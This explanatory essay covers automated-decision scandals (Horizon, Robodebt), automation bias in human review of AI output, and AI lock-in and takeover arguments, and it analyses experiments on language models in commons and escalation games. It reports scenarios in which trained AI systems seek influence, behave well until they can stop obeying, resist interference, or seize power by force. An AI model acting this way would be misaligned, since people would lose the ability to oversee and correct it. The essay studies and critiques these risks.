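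The Post Office investigated such shortfalls and brought its own prosecutions. From 2000, courts in England and Wales presumed that a computer had worked properly unless there was evidence otherwise. Subpostmasters could hardly supply that evidence, because Fujitsu held the records of Horizon's faults. Many recalled the helpline telling them that nobody else had the problem. According to Lloyd's *Post Office scandal*, the Post Office's use of Horizon led to around 1,000 wrongful prosecutions.

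In 2013 a barrister warned the Post Office that its main expert witness had failed to tell courts about faults he knew of in the Horizon software. The Post Office brought few prosecutions after that, but people convicted in its earlier prosecutions did not learn of the advice until 2020. In December 2019, after more than 500 subpostmasters had sued, a High Court judge ruled that the original version of Horizon was not reliable.

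The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry published Volume 1 of its final report, on the human impact and compensation, in July 2025. Its chair, Sir Wyn Williams, saw a real possibility that 13 people had killed themselves because of the false shortfalls. He concluded that some employees knew, or should have known, that the original Horizon could make errors, while the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". By the end of September 2026, more than 14,000 claimants had received about £1.73 billion, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

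The rest of the inquiry's report, which will cover who was responsible, had apparently not appeared by early October 2026. *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* (Post Office Scandal, 2026) attributes the delay to the process of letting people respond to proposed criticism, which the inquiry did not expect to finish before 31 August.

### What did the software add?

Much of this was ordinary institutional failure. Officials suppressed inconvenient legal advice long before they had computers, and anyone can average a year's income by hand. But without software, they could not have done this to so many people. If a manual check took three hours, 866,857 checks would take about 1,500 people a year. The software saved less labour than planned, because the online system worked so badly that the department had to hire large numbers of temporary staff to answer enquiries.

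Both systems also produced figures that looked more certain than they were. In 2019 Stuart Robert, then the minister in charge of Robodebt, publicly claimed it was accurate in 99.2% of cases, according to North Coast Voices. The commission found that he cited statistics "which he knew could not be right". The Goulburn Post also reports his reply that he had worked hard to get the legal advice and close the scheme.

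Both organisations then left ordinary people to disprove the computer's figure. BTW Media argues that this shift in the burden of proof mattered more than any new calculation, because averaging was an old method. The people who had to produce the evidence were the least able to find it. Welfare recipients needed old payslips, and subpostmasters needed Fujitsu's records.

Horizon had bugs that better engineering could have prevented, whereas Robodebt's software worked as designed but sent out false debts because the rule it applied was wrong. Robodebt also made the same mistake in so many cases that its victims soon found each other. Horizon's errors were scattered over many branches and years, which made it easier for the Post Office to treat each one as theft. This difference probably helps explain why it could defend its figures for so much longer.

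Programmers wrote the rules for both systems, so the two cases cannot show how often a language model errs or what its errors would look like. They do show that institutions may defend a computer's output against good evidence when admitting an error would harm them, and this does not depend on the type of software. A language model might have read each person's payslips and avoided Robodebt's crude averaging. But its mistakes would probably vary from case to case, as Horizon's did, and a lawyer might have no single rule to challenge.

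An algorithm that sets how much home care older Australians receive is currently in dispute. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*, which summarizes reporting in The Guardian, describes a 2026 report by the federal ombudsman. Trained assessors enter the data but cannot change the result, even when they consider it clinically wrong. The ombudsman also found that the responsible agency had not carried out the Robodebt inquiry's recommendations on making automated decisions transparent.

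### Do people catch a machine's errors?

The ombudsman wants assessors to be able to correct the algorithm. Many laws on automated decisions similarly rely on a person to review what the software proposes. This safeguard is less dependable than it sounds because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, or even when other evidence contradicts it.

In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. When a computer aid failed to report a problem, students with the aid noticed the problem 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students took it 65% of the time, although reliable instruments in front of them contradicted the recommendation.

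Expertise only partly protects people from following wrong advice. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions they thought came from an AI. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of them wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

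People make similar mistakes with language models. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose with advice from a language model. All the doctors had taken a course on using AI. The half whose advice contained deliberate errors in three cases scored 73% on average, against 85% for the others. This small preprint study involved no real patients.

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave (2026) ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. Participants could consult an AI assistant, which the researchers had secretly set to answer some questions wrongly. In the first experiment, compared with working without the assistant, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the assistant was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using the assistant also made people more confident, even when it had misled them. Paying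 for correct answers and giving feedback improved performance, but wrong advice still lowered accuracy.

Extra duties can make reviewers less effective. Jacob Beck and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check an AI's suggestions in a labelling task. Those who had to correct each error they flagged let more errors pass than those who didn't. People who distrusted AI caught more of its errors than those who liked it.

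Reviewers did better in a study of a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had caused the county's software to show staff some wrong risk scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault. The staff had spoken to the callers and could look up family records, so they could compare the score with other evidence. The experiments also planted far more errors than a good system makes. Reviewers doing the job for real may be more careful because their decisions affect people, or less careful after hundreds of correct outputs in a row.

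In "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly cannot provide the oversight required. He also thought the policies make matters worse by reassuring the public about flawed systems and shifting blame from the agency that chose the software to the clerk who approved its output. He wanted agencies to show, before using an algorithm, that it is suitable and that the planned oversight works, and to submit both claims for public approval.

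Robodebt supports Green's point about reassurance. Later versions involved more staff but still used averages, so more people applied the same unlawful rule. The hotline study suggests that his first claim is too broad, since people caught errors when they had independent information and the power to overrule the software. An agency could test whether its own reviewers catch errors by planting known ones in their work and counting how many they find.

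### When it doesn't pay to check

Someone who knows that an AI makes mistakes may still have good reason not to check its work. Suppose checking costs a user $10. The AI is wrong 2% of the time, and each error costs her $200 and other people $800. She skips the check because skipping it costs her only $4 on average, even though the average cost to everyone, including her, is $20.

Hila develops this idea in the paper on delegation and verification mentioned earlier. Users can check AI output carefully or accept it by default, and they adjust as they notice errors or tire of checking. Accepting it saves effort, and people who keep checking fall behind as more of their colleagues stop. If everyone stops, errors spread and people lose the ability to spot them. Hila calls this outcome delegation lock-in and treats it as a prisoner's dilemma. The paper adapts Arthur's model of competing technologies,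 so that delegating is worth

P(n)/C + r·n

where n is the number of people who delegate, P the quality of the results, C the effort it takes, and r the gain from working the same way as others. Unlike in Arthur's model, quality eventually falls as more people delegate.

The equation gives the payoff only for people who delegate, but the outcome also depends on what happens to those who keep checking. Suppose there are 100 users and delegating is worth 10 − 0.06n, where n is the number who delegate. Checking is worth 6 if nobody delegates. If other people's errors harm those who check just as much, checking is worth 6 − 0.06n. Delegating is then better by nearly 4 however many others delegate, so everyone delegates and gets 4 instead of 6. But if checking fully protects a user, it is always worth 6, and delegation stops spreading after 66 people. In the table of payoffs, Hila simply assumes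 that someone who checks while others delegate gets the lowest payoff.

Hila also describes two better outcomes. A minority of careful users may remain, or organisations may require people to disclose their use of AI and document their sources, enforced by audits and penalties. Like the fines on the ten boats, such rules change what each user gains by cutting corners.

Hila's model is theoretical, with no data or estimates of its quantities. Some evidence supports its assumption that people lose skill. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics where doctors had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. Doctors working without AI found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The researchers compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so changes in patients or workload could explain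 part of the fall.

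## How could AI speed up a harmful course or make it permanent?

Some researchers fear that AI could cause losses that nobody could reverse, unlike a lost medical skill, which doctors can relearn. AI might pursue bad goals more effectively than people do, or replace the people whose cooperation keeps institutions in check. It might also preserve an institution indefinitely, or repeat people's mistaken beliefs back to them until they stop doubting those beliefs. Most of these arguments are about AI that is more capable or more widely used than today's, so they depend heavily on their assumptions.

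### Wrong goals, pursued harder

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, thinks the fossil fuel industry is already an example of a machine with a bad goal. In a Financial Times column that the NZ Herald reprinted, he compares the industry to an AI system whose fixed objective is profit. He says that its components are human but it works as a machine, and that it "has outwitted the rest of the human race".

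*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) traces the general problem to the usual engineering practice of giving a machine an objective and letting it find the best way to achieve it. This works for chess, but in ordinary life people can almost never write down everything they care about. A more capable machine then does more harm, because it is better at achieving the written objective at the expense of everything else people care about. It may also take steps to stop people from interfering.

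The comparison with fossil fuels is loose, because oil companies compete with each other and their customers wanted cheap energy. Much of the harm is an externality, like the arsenic in Montana's rivers, and can be explained without superhuman cunning. The comparison shows that an organisation made up entirely of humans can defeat wider interests in pursuit of a narrow aim, but it gives no reason to think that AI would make this worse.

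In *What failure looks like* (2019), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that AI will improve faster at achieving goals people can easily measure, such as fewer reported crimes, than at achieving what they really want, such as fewer crimes.

Suppose a police chief's job depends on keeping the number of reported crimes low. An hour of patrols prevents one crime and so removes one report. An hour spent making crimes harder to report removes half a report and prevents no crime, so she sends out patrols. Then AI makes patrols twice as effective and obstruction ten times as effective. An hour of patrols now removes two reports, and an hour of obstruction removes five. If she only aims to reduce reports, she will switch to obstruction, and the police will prevent no crime even though AI has made their patrols more effective. If AI had improved both activities equally, she would have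 had no reason to switch.

In this case the city's leaders do not learn of the harm, because their figures keep improving. Christiano expected that even videos of an AI's work would still look fine to people after things had gone badly wrong, and that the real problem would be in facts too complicated for them to follow. His later talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* described a world in which very few people understand the most important fields. He said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that people might then be unable to go back, because AI systems would by that stage be doing almost everything and would not want people to reverse the changes.

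The second half of Christiano's 2019 post describes a more dramatic scenario, in which training might accidentally produce AI systems that seek influence. These systems would tend to spread because they are good at gaining it. They could behave well until a crisis gave them a chance to stop obeying. Christiano agreed with a critic, Carl Shulman, that machines would probably take power by force soon after people lost control of events.

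Shulman doubted that the slow decline in the first half would last long. He argued that if people had fairly well aligned AI, they would immediately use it to build better aligned AI and undo the damage. If they had already lost the power to do that, they would soon lose nearly everything. Christiano thought the most likely outcome was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

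People can also measure the same thing in more than one way. Since the 1970s, the United States government has surveyed households about crime, including crimes never reported to the police. AI could make such surveys cheaper and compare them with police records. But somebody outside the police has to pay for the survey and be willing to read it. The officials behind Robodebt paid for a critical report and never took delivery of it.

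Russell would prefer to change the machine, by making it uncertain about what people want. Suppose a household robot thinks a plan has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 20% chance of costing her 20. If it simply goes ahead, she can expect

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4

If it asks first and she approves only good plans, she can expect

0.8 × 10 = 8

A robot built to serve a person's interests has a reason to let that person stop it, unless it is certain of its objective.

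This assumes that she can recognise a bad plan. Suppose she judges plans as the least experienced radiologists in the previous section judged the AI's suggestions, approving 80% of the good ones and also 80% of the bad ones. Asking her then brings

0.8 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.8 × 20 = 3.2

which is less than if the robot had never asked. Russell's proposal protects people only while they can still judge what the machine is doing, and this is the ability that Christiano expects them to lose.

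### Production that nobody steers

AI could make a harmful course permanent by making people dependent on the companies causing the harm. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes scenarios in which humanity dies out and no single person or machine is mainly responsible. In the first, companies adopt software that does their managers' jobs, and those that don't adopt it fall behind. Automated builders, utilities and suppliers of materials trade with each other until they need nothing from anyone else. They sell people so many cheap goods that nobody can convince a court they are doing harm, and even their boards cannot tell whether the companies are serving people or only keeping them quiet. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on these companies for basic needs and cannot shut them down. The companies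 then gradually use up the farmland and drinking water that people need to survive.

Critch retells the story with the details changed. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, regulators demand detailed reports, but some countries loosen their rules to attract the automated companies, and stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. He compares the process to a group of friends walking to a restaurant, who will get there no matter who is in front, even if one of them wanders off for a while. Shutting down one company would therefore achieve little, so he wants to reduce the competitive pressure itself.

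This is the ten boats' original problem on a much larger scale, except that stopping keeps getting harder. At first, a company that stops alone only loses business. By the end of the version with the regulators, governments can't find a way to stop production without a civil war against the companies and everyone who relies on them.

Christiano objected that an AI that does what a company's shareholders want should spend money on keeping them alive when water runs short, and that an automated chief executive could warn the board long before that. Critch replied that the board would already have told the chief executive to consult it less often, because meetings slowed the company down. Every board would like all the companies to slow down, but the boards would fail to reach an agreement.

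Critch's reply explains why boards might supervise too little while business is good. It is less convincing about the end of his stories, when the owners can see the danger and no longer care much about speed. His stories depend on the owners losing control before they have a strong reason to use it. That could happen if the harm stays hidden, as Christiano feared, but then competition is only part of the explanation.

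Regulators sometimes hold a technology back for decades, although the ones Critch describes always fall behind. Italy closed its last nuclear power stations by 1990 after a referendum, and European farmers grow almost no genetically modified crops. These countries gave up useful technologies that others kept, but Italy could import electricity, and neither choice left a country powerless against its rivals. Critch assumes that automation would bring a far larger advantage, as Alexander and Bostrom do in their arguments about competition.

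### When institutions no longer need people

Critch's companies become dangerous once they can do without people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this idea to the state and culture. By gradual disempowerment they mean the loss of human influence over all three as AI replaces the people these depend on. No AI has to rebel, and AI needn't make any sudden leap in ability. They make six claims:

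- Economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
- People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because these systems need human work and thought.
- As the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken.
- Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
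- Trouble in one system spreads to the others, for example when a company uses its profits to change the law.
- If the systems drift far enough together, people will be unable to command resources or affect what happens, and might even struggle to survive.

The fourth claim repeats Russell's and Christiano's worry. The second is the most original. Kulveit and colleagues note that about 60% of American national income has gone to workers for over a century. Governments rely largely on taxes from those workers, and they need people to serve as soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues argue that we may underestimate how much this dependence on people matters because every society so far has had it.

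Suppose neglecting schools and hospitals would save a government 10 a year, but would also make workers less productive and reduce its revenue from taxes on wages by a fifth. If those taxes bring in 80 a year, the government loses 16 to save 10. If machines have taken over most of the work and the taxes bring in only 20, it loses 4 and comes out ahead by 6. The constitution is the same and citizens can still vote, but the government no longer gains financially by stopping the neglect, so voters would have to pressure it to stop.

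Kulveit and colleagues argue that people may well notice what is happening and still fail to stop it, because each defence can weaken another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people come to depend on a government that no longer depends on them. If it polices the culture that AI produces, it gains power over what citizens can read and say. Giving citizens more direct power over the government helps only if AI hasn't already shaped what they want. AI companies also grow richer and can spend more on influencing politicians and the public. A country that limits AI may also become weaker than those that don't.

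Noticing meets only the first of the four conditions. People would still have to act together, both within and across countries, and be able to bear the loss of what AI provides.

The decline might be comfortable for a long time. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people live well but decide less and less. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are livelier than ever but have little influence over the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people could no longer afford land, energy or other necessities because machines would outbid them. People might not be able to foresee this from their wages. In one simulation that the paper draws on, by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise at first and then collapse before machines can do every job.

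Estimates of the danger are personal judgements. Critch, whom the paper quotes, wrote in 2024 that he saw about a 50% chance of humanity handing over control in a way that leads to its extinction, most probably between 2030 and 2040, but he did not derive that figure from a model or data set.

### How much does human work protect people?

The idea that institutions treat people well because they need their work has exceptions. Slave plantations needed human labour more than almost any modern business does, and their owners responded with violence. Workers gain power from being needed only if they can leave, strike or fight back. Pensioners are the opposite exception. They do little paid work, yet governments in rich democracies treat them fairly well. They vote in large numbers, and most workers expect to become pensioners. This suggests that votes can protect people who no longer work, at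 least while other people still staff the tax office and the army.

Oil-rich states offer a better test, because oil revenue makes their governments less dependent on taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues use them as their main precedent. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine named their version of the argument "the intelligence curse" (2025), after the "resource curse" that economists associate with oil. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that those relying more on oil tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over many decades and found that they did not generally become less democratic as their oil income grew. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that the harm to democracy appeared after the 1970s, when governments took over much of the industry from foreign companies.

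Norway found its oil in 1969, when it was already a stable democracy, and it has remained one. Established institutions may therefore protect people even when the government has a source of money other than taxes. But the Norwegian state still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and collect its taxes, so its experience is weak evidence about a state that could automate both.

People might also keep their influence by owning the machines. If shareholders receive the profits of automated companies, they can keep spending and lobbying without working. Kulveit and colleagues answer with an example from Beren Millidge, who works on AI. English landowners began the industrial revolution with most of the country's wealth, but still lost power to manufacturers. The example supports only the milder version of the argument, because the landowners stayed rich for generations and the House of Lords,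 which they dominated, kept its veto over most legislation until 1911. Ownership also doesn't help people who own very little. The Federal Reserve estimates that the poorer half of American households holds only about 2.5% of household wealth.

If everyone had an AI adviser that was loyal to them and as capable as those that companies use, it could warn them early and read the laws that nobody has time to read. Kulveit and colleagues list AI delegates of this kind among their proposed remedies. But loyalty to one person doesn't solve a collective action problem. In the original bay, an honest adviser would tell each skipper that she gains 3 by making the extra trip. It would help the fleet only if it could also find an agreement that the others would keep.

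The first of the six claims may overstate how much influence citizens have now. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) studied 1,779 proposed changes in American policy and found that average citizens had almost no independent effect on policy after accounting for the preferences of the rich and of organised interests. Other researchers pointed out that middle-income and rich Americans had agreed on about 90% of these proposals, and that when they disagreed, the rich got their way only 53% of the time. If Gilens and Page are right, Americans have less influence to lose than Kulveit and colleagues suppose, but also less to use in resisting its loss.

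Subramanyam Sahoo's *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance, Circa 2049* (2026) treats lost skill as a cause of further losses. Officials delegate decisions because AI is faster, then get out of practice, which makes the next delegation harder to resist. Hila's model of users who stop checking AI output follows the same pattern. Neither shows how quickly real officials would lose their skills, or what it would take to preserve them. Airline pilots who rely on autopilots practise emergencies in simulators, and a ministry could similarly reserve some cases for people. That would cost money every year, so it might be an early target for budget cuts.

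Kulveit and colleagues say that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment. They propose measuring it first, for instance by tracking AI's share of national income and how many major company decisions AI makes. They also suggest requiring human oversight of important decisions and taxing the income AI produces, but they expect most such limits only to delay disempowerment, because everyone who obeys them gives up something valuable.

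The strongest version of the thesis holds only if AI replaces nearly all human work, including governing, and competition puts every country that holds back at a disadvantage. People would also have to lose their votes and property, or find that these no longer work, before using them to change course. Each step is possible, but the evidence from oil states and earlier technologies doesn't show that one leads to the next. The weaker version, that people whose work becomes less necessary will have to rely more on votes and legal rights, is much better supported.

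### Institutions that never grow old

Even brutal institutions have usually changed in the end because they were staffed by people. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but the coup collapsed after commanders and special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament. Leaders also die, and their successors want different things or read the founding documents differently.

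In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman asked whether AI could end such changes. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do practically any mental work a person can. They argued that AGI would let people store a detailed record of their values without loss and build institutions of AI systems that faithfully pursued those values. They also argued that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up and armed such an institution, it could last for millions of years, perhaps trillions.

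The institution could store AI systems that understood what the founders wanted and run a fresh copy for each new case, so it would not have to rely on a short written constitution. Other copies would check that none had changed, and machines would replace the soldiers and officials who might disobey.

Copying is powerful protection against accidental change. If each stored copy has a 1% chance of damage in any year, a single copy has only a 37% chance of lasting a century intact (0.99¹⁰⁰). With seven copies, and a yearly repair of any copy that differs from the majority, the stored values can change only if at least four copies are damaged in the same year. That would happen about once in three million years if the copies fail independently. But a flaw shared by all seven would be preserved, because the repair only corrects copies that differ from the majority.

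For people living under such an institution, the second and third conditions for stopping could fail permanently. A new leader can sometimes end a war that the previous one would not. This institution would never get a new leader, and nobody inside it would refuse an order. It might measure exactly how much harm it was doing and still continue because its founders' values required it to.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim that AI could make a society's course permanent, but they don't predict that it will or say whether that would be good. Their scenario requires people to build AGI and learn to align it so reliably that it never drifts. Rival powers must then agree on what to preserve, or one of them must defeat the rest. Christiano's scenario is almost the reverse, with people failing to make AI do what they want. The two dangers therefore shouldn't be added together as if both could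 happen in the same world at the same time.

Founders could also instruct the institution to let later generations change its values. Some would probably want to, since people who expect to learn more have a reason not to bind themselves completely. But a ruler who fears his successors has a reason to prevent such changes. If his regime outlived him by only two centuries, it could harm many generations, and it would need secure control of only one country.

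In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues more broadly that decisions made within the next century could have effects that don't fade as later generations make their own choices. Besides institutions that AI enforces, he considers leaders who live indefinitely and people who choose the values of the beings that come after them. Groups that settle distant parts of space might also become almost impossible to conquer. He treats these as serious possibilities, but nobody has evidence about institutions that lasted even ten thousand years, so any estimate of how long AI-enforced ones could last rests on reasoning about technology.

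### When people and models repeat each other's mistakes

A society could also continue a harmful course because everyone has become sure that it is right, so that nobody in authority learns of the harm. A language model learns from what people write, and people then learn from the model. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that this loop can leave a whole population confident of something false, because people hear their own opinions back from the AI and mistake them for independent evidence.

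Their mathematical model has one AI and N − 1 users, all trying to estimate the same number. Each user repeatedly takes imprecise measurements and tells the AI her current estimate and how confident she is. The AI combines everyone's estimates and reports the result, which each user combines with her own estimate. She doesn't realise that the AI's answer already includes her earlier opinion, so she counts it twice. Her updated estimate goes back to the AI, and everyone counts it again.

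Suppose λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each user's estimate and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the AI's, where 1 would mean full trust. Each time an old piece of evidence travels from the AI to the users and back, its weight is multiplied by

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If this is below 1, old evidence fades and the users eventually find the right answer. At 0.9, for example, evidence keeps only about 0.5% of its weight after 50 round trips. At 1.1, the same evidence by then counts about 117 times as much as it did at first. New measurements cannot keep up, so the group becomes ever more certain of an estimate that depends on its earliest errors. With 100 users, this happens if both weights exceed 0.1.

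The result is less alarming than it sounds, because Qiu and colleagues prove only that the group will not settle on exactly the right number. It may come very close. If 100 people measure something independently, the average of even their first measurements typically has only a tenth of the error of a single measurement. The error is large only if many people start out wrong in the same direction, as they might about a moral question or a common prejudice. The model also assumes that users never discover where the AI gets its opinions. Qiu and colleagues mention that fact-checking and sources of AI knowledge that don't depend on users could prevent lock-in.

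They then simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, playing people with opinions about four topics from an online debating forum. One topic was whether population decline would be good for future generations. In each round, the simulated people consulted an "authority", another copy of the model that had read and summarised all their opinions. On every topic, opinions started spread out and ended bunched near one extreme, and this result held across eight runs.

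This simulation is weak evidence about human beings. The researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority and gave them no new facts that might have changed their minds. The same model played everyone, so any tendency it has to agree with itself would produce the same result. The simulation does show what lock-in could look like. Opinions became less varied well before everyone agreed, which gave the researchers a sign to look for in real conversations.

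The researchers used WildChat, a collection of conversations between about 167,000 people and versions of ChatGPT over one year. After removing conversations that looked automated, they measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were. Their main measure covered ideas about morality, politics or religion. If the hypothesis is right, variety should fall over time, and fall faster after the provider switches to a version trained on newer data.

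The first prediction was only partly supported, since variety in these ideas fell among people who used GPT-4 but rose among those who used GPT-3.5. The evidence for the second was stronger, because on the main measure the trend turned downwards at all three version changes for which there were data. Other measures gave less consistent results. In an analysis that followed the most active 1% of users and allowed for differences between them, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

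Even a clear fall in variety would not show that users had adopted false beliefs. People may ask about fewer subjects because they have learned what a chatbot is good for, and a new version may attract different users or answer in a different style. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they don't yet know why the drops occurred. An AI company could test whether training on users' conversations affects what users believe by randomly assigning them a model trained with or without recent conversations, then asking both groups about their beliefs.

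## Do AI systems stop when a course turns harmful?

Most of the arguments in the previous section concern AI that does not yet exist, but researchers can already put language models in charge of a failing investment, a shared resource or one side in an international crisis. Many of their experiments borrow tasks that psychologists and economists designed for people. In some experiments the models stopped promptly, but in others they drained a reserve they depended on or never backed down.

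### Failing investments

In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) gave Staw's investment task to o4-mini, a small OpenAI model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. The model played a financial executive at a declining company and split $20 million between two divisions. The company had funded one of them five years earlier. The model had made that choice itself in half of the 2,000 trials, and a predecessor had made it in the other half.

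When the chosen division had kept losing money, the model gave the division an average of $4.65 million if the model had made the first choice and $5.18 million if it hadn't. Staw's students gave about $13 million when they had made the first choice and the division had kept losing money. When the division had recovered, the model gave it about $14 million in either case. Responsibility for the first choice therefore had a small effect, in the opposite direction from Staw's, and even that may come from the wording, because only the responsible executive read that his job depended on sound judgement.

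The model may also have recognised Staw's experiment from its training data. The prompts kept his two divisions and dates from the 1960s and 1970s, and textbooks have described the experiment for decades. A model trained on text that says investors should cut their losses in this task may do so without being good at giving up other projects.

In another 2,000 trials, o4-mini advised a vice-president who had made the first choice and now proposed either to continue with the same division or to switch. After losses, the model never endorsed continuing, but it endorsed switching only 12.6% of the time, so an executive who wanted to stop would usually have met an objection too. When the first division was doing well, the model endorsed 85.8% of proposals to abandon it and 5.6% of proposals to stay with it. Weighing costs and benefits seems unlikely to produce that pattern. Barkett and colleagues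 report that the model supported escalation in 26% of cases overall, but this figure counts every endorsement, including endorsements of switching.

In 500 trials, two copies of o4-mini exchanged three rounds of messages about a failing investment before the decision. The pairs escalated 46.2% of the time when one copy was in charge and the other only advised, and 99.2% of the time when the two were equals. Barkett and colleagues suggest that the search for consensus may reinforce a poor decision, as Janis thought it did in close-knit groups, but they did not test this explanation.

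The paper's report of this study contains mistakes. It gives the average share of the money that went to one division as 0.462 for the unequal pairs and 0.992 for the equal ones, which are the same figures as the escalation rates. Those averages cannot be right if the overall average was 0.487, as the same table states. The discussion also lists this study among those in which the model behaved rationally. The 99.2% escalation rate for equal pairs is a good reason to test groups of AI agents separately, but it is a poor estimate of how often they would escalate until someone repeats the experiment with other models.

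In the last study, the prompt gave the model strong reasons to continue. The model played a finance executive who had championed a declining division for over two decades and held stock options tied to it. The executive also faced a divorce, a child's college fees and possible job loss. Over 2,000 trials, the model gave the failing division an average of 69% of a $50 million budget.

Barkett and colleagues treat this as escalation of commitment. But someone whose stock options lose value when a division does has a financial reason to support it, whatever the company has already spent. The character's position is much like that of the leader in the earlier war example. The model may therefore just have been playing the character accurately.

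### Shared resources

In 2024 Giorgio Piatti and colleagues published GovSim, a simulation in which groups of language models share a renewable resource. Most groups depleted the resource, and the smaller models did so consistently despite good intentions. Groups did better when each model was prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way.

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, looked for the point at which such groups begin to take too much. Four copies of one model played households with a shared energy reserve. Each household needed 10 kilowatt-hours a night and had 7.25 to spare from the day, so together they were 11 short. The reserve could hold 60 and started half full. Each day it gained

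r × S × (1 − S/60)

where S is the amount already in it and r sets the speed. Like a fish population, it grew fastest when it was neither nearly empty nor nearly full. The researchers left everything else unchanged and varied r, so that the most the reserve could gain in a day ranged from 13.75, more than the households needed, down to 9.17.

At the lowest setting, if the households draw all 11, the reserve falls from 30 to about 28.2 in the first round. The loss then grows, because a smaller reserve gains less. By the time it holds 10, it gains only about 5.1 a day, and the households are losing 5.9 a round instead of 1.8. Restraint at the start would have been cheap. The four households had to save about 1.8 between them, which is less than 5% of what they used at night. (These figures leave out wear on the reserve, which the simulation included.)

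The researchers ran the game for 24 rounds with GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3. They told each player to keep its own electricity supply going and warned that heavy use could reduce the reserve for everyone. When the reserve could refill fast enough to meet the households' needs, all three models kept it at or very near a sustainable level. When it couldn't, all three overdrew it. At the lowest setting, 29 of 30 groups emptied the reserve. More than 90% of the electricity they had to take from the public grid came in the second half of the game, so the groups that overdrew the reserve also suffered the consequences.

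Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that a planner acting for all four households could have kept the reserve going. Four selfish households could have done the same if each valued service in the next round at 95% of service now. At 90%, they would have drained it about as badly as the models did. In the ten boats' repeated game, too, restraint was the better choice only if the future counted for enough. The comparison doesn't prove that the models were impatient, because a player that misunderstood how the reserve refills would have behaved the same way. The calculation is also approximate and considers only households that follow a fixed rule.

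Unlike Ostrom's villagers, these players could not talk, make rules or see what the others took. Each round, the prompt gave the current level of the reserve but not earlier levels, so a player could not watch it fall. People also do badly under such conditions, as Ostrom, Walker and Gardner's players did when they could not talk. No people played the energy game, so it cannot show whether language models would manage a shared resource worse than people in the same position.

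### Does more reasoning help?

Reasoning for longer might help a model notice that the reserve is in danger. When the researchers let the models reason more in the energy game, Gemini's average shortfall from the sustainable level fell by more than three-quarters, but GPT's and Grok's did not clearly change.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, drew a gloomier conclusion from a game in which players contribute to a common fund. Seven copies of a model each received 20 tokens a round for 15 rounds. Before contributing, each player could join either a group whose members could reward and fine each other or one without such powers. The researchers multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among its members. If all seven players were in the same group, each got back only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, of every token they contributed.

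Llama-3.3-70B, which answers without lengthy reasoning, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, compared with 18.3 for people in a similar experiment from 2006. OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons at length, contributed 5.4. One of its explanations correctly included the point that contributing nothing would bring it the highest payoff. The prompt had not told it to care about the group.

The title *Corrupted by Reasoning* claims more than these results can support, because Llama and o1-mini come from different companies and differ in much besides reasoning. A fairer comparison uses one model at different settings. OpenAI's o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning effort, with 9.3 tokens at low, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, although the last figure comes from a single run.

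Contributing more did not make the o3-mini players richer. At high effort they earned about 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 each would have had if nobody had contributed. Fines probably caused the loss, because each one cost the sender 1 token and the recipient 3. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner's silent groups also lost their gains to fines.

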